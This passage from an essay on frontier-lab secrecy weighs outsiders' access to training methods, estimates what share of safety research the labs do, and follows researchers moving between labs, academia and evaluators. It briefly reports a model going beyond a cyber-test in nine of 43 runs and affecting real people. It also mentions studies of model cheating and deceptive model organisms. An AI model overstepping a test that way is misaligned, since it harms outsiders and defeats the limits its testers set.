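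Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluator's work. This worked better in another METR investigation in 2026, of OpenAI agents' behaviour in a hacking incident involving the company Hugging Face. METR kept its prompts and code private, but Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the published evidence about as well as its authors can. The Anthropic investigation concerned how the company improves its models. A company can probably disclose much more detail about its models' behaviour, which the OpenAI investigation covered, without helping its rivals.

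Congress could also obtain the full evidence by subpoena, without Anthropic publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed this, and Mowshowitz supports it. Legislators would then know what METR knew, but universities would learn it only if the legislators released it.

### What other outsiders can see

Most other arrangements give outsiders access to a model but not to its training methods. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute could discover and report this just by observing the model's behaviour. But when Golechha and colleagues at the same institute tried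 to reproduce Anthropic's study of cheating, they were held up because they didn't know Anthropic's training methods. Working for a government body that tests Claude evidently didn't entitle them to that information.

The European Union has a stronger legal claim to information about training, because its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and give the documentation to the European AI Office on request. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so university researchers don't learn them this way either.

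METR has had a middle level of access at several companies. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, by backlist, describes a project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could use publicly.

Academics usually get much less access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free credits for querying their models. The credits make large experiments on a model's behaviour affordable, but researchers get the same answers as paying customers and can't see the weights, the training data or the methods.

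The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, connects rival companies and leaves academics out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That list does not include training methods, so the agreement does not give companies a way to obtain the know-how they compete over. But a warning that one company sends through the Forum can reach its competitors without reaching a university that works on the same problem. Rivals therefore get safety information sooner than outsiders do, without hiring each other's staff or discovering it independently.

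## Where safety researchers work, and who moves in and out of the labs

If researchers outside the labs do only a small share of safety research, secrecy can slow them badly without slowing the whole field much. Estimates of their share depend on what counts as safety research and on whether one counts people, papers or money. Frontier developers employ about a tenth of safety researchers by one count and more than two-fifths by another.

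### Counting people

A September 2025 estimate put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 620, across 68 active organisations, roughly double the estimate for 2022. Its compiler listed every such organisation they could find and guessed how many people did this work at each. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of 90 people, or 15% of those counted. Most of the others worked at universities, nonprofits and government bodies, though some were at startups such as Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The largest employer on the list was Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50.

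The list's compiler inferred the labs' figures partly from their published research, and one reader was surprised by how low the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were. The list probably also undercounts researchers outside the labs. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many academics work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers.

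In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Olson made a separate count of the labs' safety staff and presented the result as alarmingly small in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI.

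That is 13 times as many people at OpenAI as on the list from six months earlier. OpenAI can hardly have hired that fast, so the two counts must use different definitions of safety work. Olson's count may include people who stop ChatGPT from giving harmful advice as well as those who study whether future models will deceive their developers. Replacing the older figures for these four labs with Olson's raises the frontier developers' share of technical safety staff from 15% to about 42%.

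The 2025 estimate also covers nearly 500 people working on AI policy, governance and advocacy, only 20 of them at frontier developers. Counting these people lowers the developers' share to 10%, though the list left out all of Anthropic's policy staff.

OpenAI has since made its safety staff harder to count. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 and that the company merged safety with research under a new vice president. After such a merger, the same people could do the same work but no longer appear in a count of safety teams.

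### Counting papers and money

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 were about interpreting what happens inside a model, and 10 were about making models reliable in unusual situations. Only one was about *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. None dealt with keeping control of a model that might be working against its developer.

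Delaney and colleagues' figures show that the companies were leaving some subjects to others, but not who did more research, because they didn't count outsiders' papers. They doubted that companies would have much more reason to study model organisms in future, and suggested that the subject might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. Yet Anthropic soon took it up, in its auditing experiment of early 2025 and then in its study of cheating, which shows that labs can quickly move into a subject they had left to outsiders.

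The count of 80 papers is also too low. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out everything the companies kept private. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, that he had checked the part of the data he knew best and found that it lacked about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six leading American universities. The companies published 383 of the papers, or 33%, and the universities published the other 795. Dividing each paper among institutions in proportion to how many of its authors work at each raises the companies' share to about 36%.

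Strauss and colleagues define safety research much more broadly than Delaney and colleagues do, including work on bias, misinformation and the use of AI in medicine. Universities do nearly all the research on bias, so a narrower definition would probably raise the companies' share. Including other universities, and the nonprofits that Strauss and colleagues left out, would lower the companies' share.

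The companies' papers also have more influence than you would expect from their number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Some of these citations are due to the companies' fame, since many people use their models and cite the papers that describe them. But outsiders also build on what the labs publish, as three teams did with Anthropic's study of cheating.

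Publication counts depend heavily on which sources are searched. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found that the share about safety was falling at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate website, which Finke had not searched. Finke also knows safety researchers at DeepMind who find it harder to get permission to publish, so DeepMind may do more safety work than its papers show.

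The developers' share of the money is probably larger than their share of the people, because they pay more and have more chips. Anthropic released data on its safety spending in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026), but there seems to be no matching total for universities and nonprofits. The last row of the table therefore assumes, for illustration, that counting the chips they use, a safety researcher at a frontier lab costs four times as much as one elsewhere.

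| What is counted | Companies' share |
|---|---|
| Technical and policy staff, 2025 list | 10% |
| Technical staff, 2025 list | 15% |
| Technical staff, with Olson's figures for four labs | 42% |
| Safety and reliability papers, five companies and six universities | 33% |
| The same papers, divided by authorship | 36% |
| Money spent on technical staff, if a lab researcher costs four times as much | 41% to 74% |

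These shares affect how easily the argument reaches the three-eighths threshold in the invented example. If outsiders do 85% of the research, at least 44% of their work must need the method to reach it. If they do 58%, at least 65% of their work must need it, which looks high given how much the three outside teams learned about cheating without Anthropic's secrets. If they do 26%, the argument fails even if all their work needs the method, unless one also counts the delay to safety teams at rival labs.

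### From universities and nonprofits into the labs

These shares keep changing as the labs hire outsiders. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a study of nearly seven million papers that estimated which researchers were likely to leave a university for industry in the following year. Among AI researchers about five years into their careers, those whose work ranked among the most cited were 100 times as likely to leave as ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. This compares the most sought-after group with one of the least, so it gives little indication of how many people leave in total. It does suggest that companies hire a large share of the most-cited researchers.

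The study covers AI research in general, but safety research loses people in the same way. Sam Bowman, who ran an alignment research group at New York University, went to Anthropic, and according to the 2025 list, the group closed in 2024 after two years. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as the labs draw professors and students away, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

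Secrecy probably adds to this movement. A researcher whose project depends on a lab's private methods has a strong reason to take a job there, while one who can work with open-weight models can more easily stay at a university. Delaney and colleagues similarly think interpretability suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models. Over time, the researchers who remain outside will tend to be those whose work depends least on the labs' secrets. A survey of their projects would then show little delay from secrecy, partly because the people it delayed most had already left for the labs.

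The effect of a researcher's move on the field depends on whether the lab publishes the results. Suppose a university researcher needs the secret method from the invented example, which outsiders would otherwise get in month 24. If the developer hires the researcher in month 2 and the project takes a year, the work is finished in month 14. After a six-month wait for approval, outsiders can read it in month 20, before the researcher could have started it at the university. If the developer never publishes the work, only its own safety team has the result, and there is one fewer researcher working outside the lab.

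Researchers care about being able to publish. Schneier and Sanders report that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% below those of comparable jobs that forbid it (about $240,000 instead of $300,000, for example). But companies that forbid publication can afford the higher salaries, which universities usually can't match.

A lab that lets its staff publish may still discourage certain subjects. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had developed a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of AGI, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo had left by then and was openly critical of the company, but his account resembles what Steven Adler remembered about papers on threats to humanity's survival.

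### From the labs to outside organisations

Some safety researchers leave the labs. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, announced a move to METR, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month over the risk of human extinction. His announcement drew a surge of public attention to the dangers of AI, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

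In October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), addressed to researchers he trained and to those who learned from his work. If many of them left, outsiders would do a larger share of safety research, and those who left would bring some knowledge of the labs with them.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives the labs' secrecy as one reason for leaving. Benton argues that the public won't support limits on AI progress while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies", and that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside finding out. As with Kokotajlo's proposals, a company could address this complaint without publishing how it trains its models.

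A former member of a lab's safety team brings an evaluator practical knowledge that no document contains, such as what records the lab keeps, which internal tests its staff trust, and which reassuring phrases in a risk report hide a disagreement. Benton could use that knowledge at METR to suggest what to ask for and notice when an answer leaves something out, without disclosing any training methods.

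Some of this knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. At the rate of improvement RAND cites, the best training method a researcher knew on leaving a lab will, two years later, need eight times as much compute as the newest method for the same result. If progress has since doubled in speed, that gap will open in one year. Knowledge of how a safety team gets overruled, or of which signs of honesty a model can easily fake, should stay useful for longer.

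Benton left about ten weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and may have seen early versions of it. By the end of 2027 he is unlikely to know much about Anthropic's newest models from his time there. METR can partly solve this problem because its agreements with developers give it newer information, which a former employee can help to interpret. A professor who hires a former lab employee gets that person's judgement but not the newer information.

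### What former employees may say

People who leave a lab remain bound by confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign a nondisparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After press reports that month, OpenAI dropped the requirement, said it would not take back anyone's shares, and released former employees from the promise unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

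A nondisparagement clause can stop a former employee from calling OpenAI careless, even if the remark reveals nothing private. A confidentiality clause allows the remark but may forbid sharing the evidence for it. So when OpenAI gave up its nondisparagement clauses, former staff could warn the public more freely, but they still could not explain to a university how the company trained its models.

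*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter that VentureBeat printed in full, addressed the remaining restrictions. Its signers were current and former employees of frontier AI companies, most of them from OpenAI. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

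Public statements by people who leave tend to express concern without giving technical details. Benton describes the race between companies and says that many former colleagues are terrified of what they are building, but includes nothing that would help anybody train a model or repeat one of Anthropic's experiments. Readers usefully learn how worried well-informed people are, but they can't check the reasons.

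Safety researchers can also share information with outsiders while still working at a lab, but they can be fired for it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given the confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

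OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the three were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

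Outsiders don't know what the three researchers shared, so they can't tell whether OpenAI overreacted. The researchers feared that the way the company talked about the firings would discourage others from speaking freely. If they were right, colleagues may now tell evaluators less than the rules allow because they aren't sure what is permitted.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 for "leaking information". *OpenAI #8* summarises his account, in which the information was not secret and the real cause was a memo he had sent to the board about the company's poor security. OpenAI had not responded to his account when the summary appeared. Aschenbrenner later argued for far stricter secrecy, so a dispute with a lab over confidentiality doesn't always turn a researcher against keeping secrets.

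### Safety researchers who join a rival lab

Safety researchers also move from one frontier developer to another. In the best-known case, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers to found Anthropic. They left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025).

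Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had lost out to new products. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research.

In February 2026 Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, leaving Anthropic's safety staff to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads the company's work on catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI had reassigned one previous holder of the post, Aleksander Madry, in 2024, and a later head of the team had stepped down. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate".

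Scandinaro presumably knew a good deal about how Anthropic handles safety, perhaps including which tests had given false reassurance. Similar knowledge of what failed makes capabilities researchers valuable to rival labs. There is no public evidence of what OpenAI learned from him, or of what Meta learned from its recruits. But if hiring spreads training know-how, it probably spreads safety know-how too.

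If safety researchers make up 3.4% of the labs' employees and change jobs as often as everyone else, about one in 30 people who move is a safety researcher. The labs publish more about safety than about training, so a rival has less left to learn by hiring a safety researcher than by hiring someone who works on training.

Know-how about safety overlaps with know-how about making models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's choices between answers to steer a model's training, began as a safety technique, and Delaney and colleagues note that it also makes models more helpful to users. Leike helped develop it years before he joined Anthropic. A lab that hires someone with that background to improve safety may also get a more useful product, and it would be hard to say which kind of know-how had moved.

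Neither Leike's move nor Scandinaro's did much for safety researchers outside the labs. A nonprofit that wanted to hire Scandinaro would have had to compete with OpenAI, which had advertised the job with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, according to Tang's *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*.
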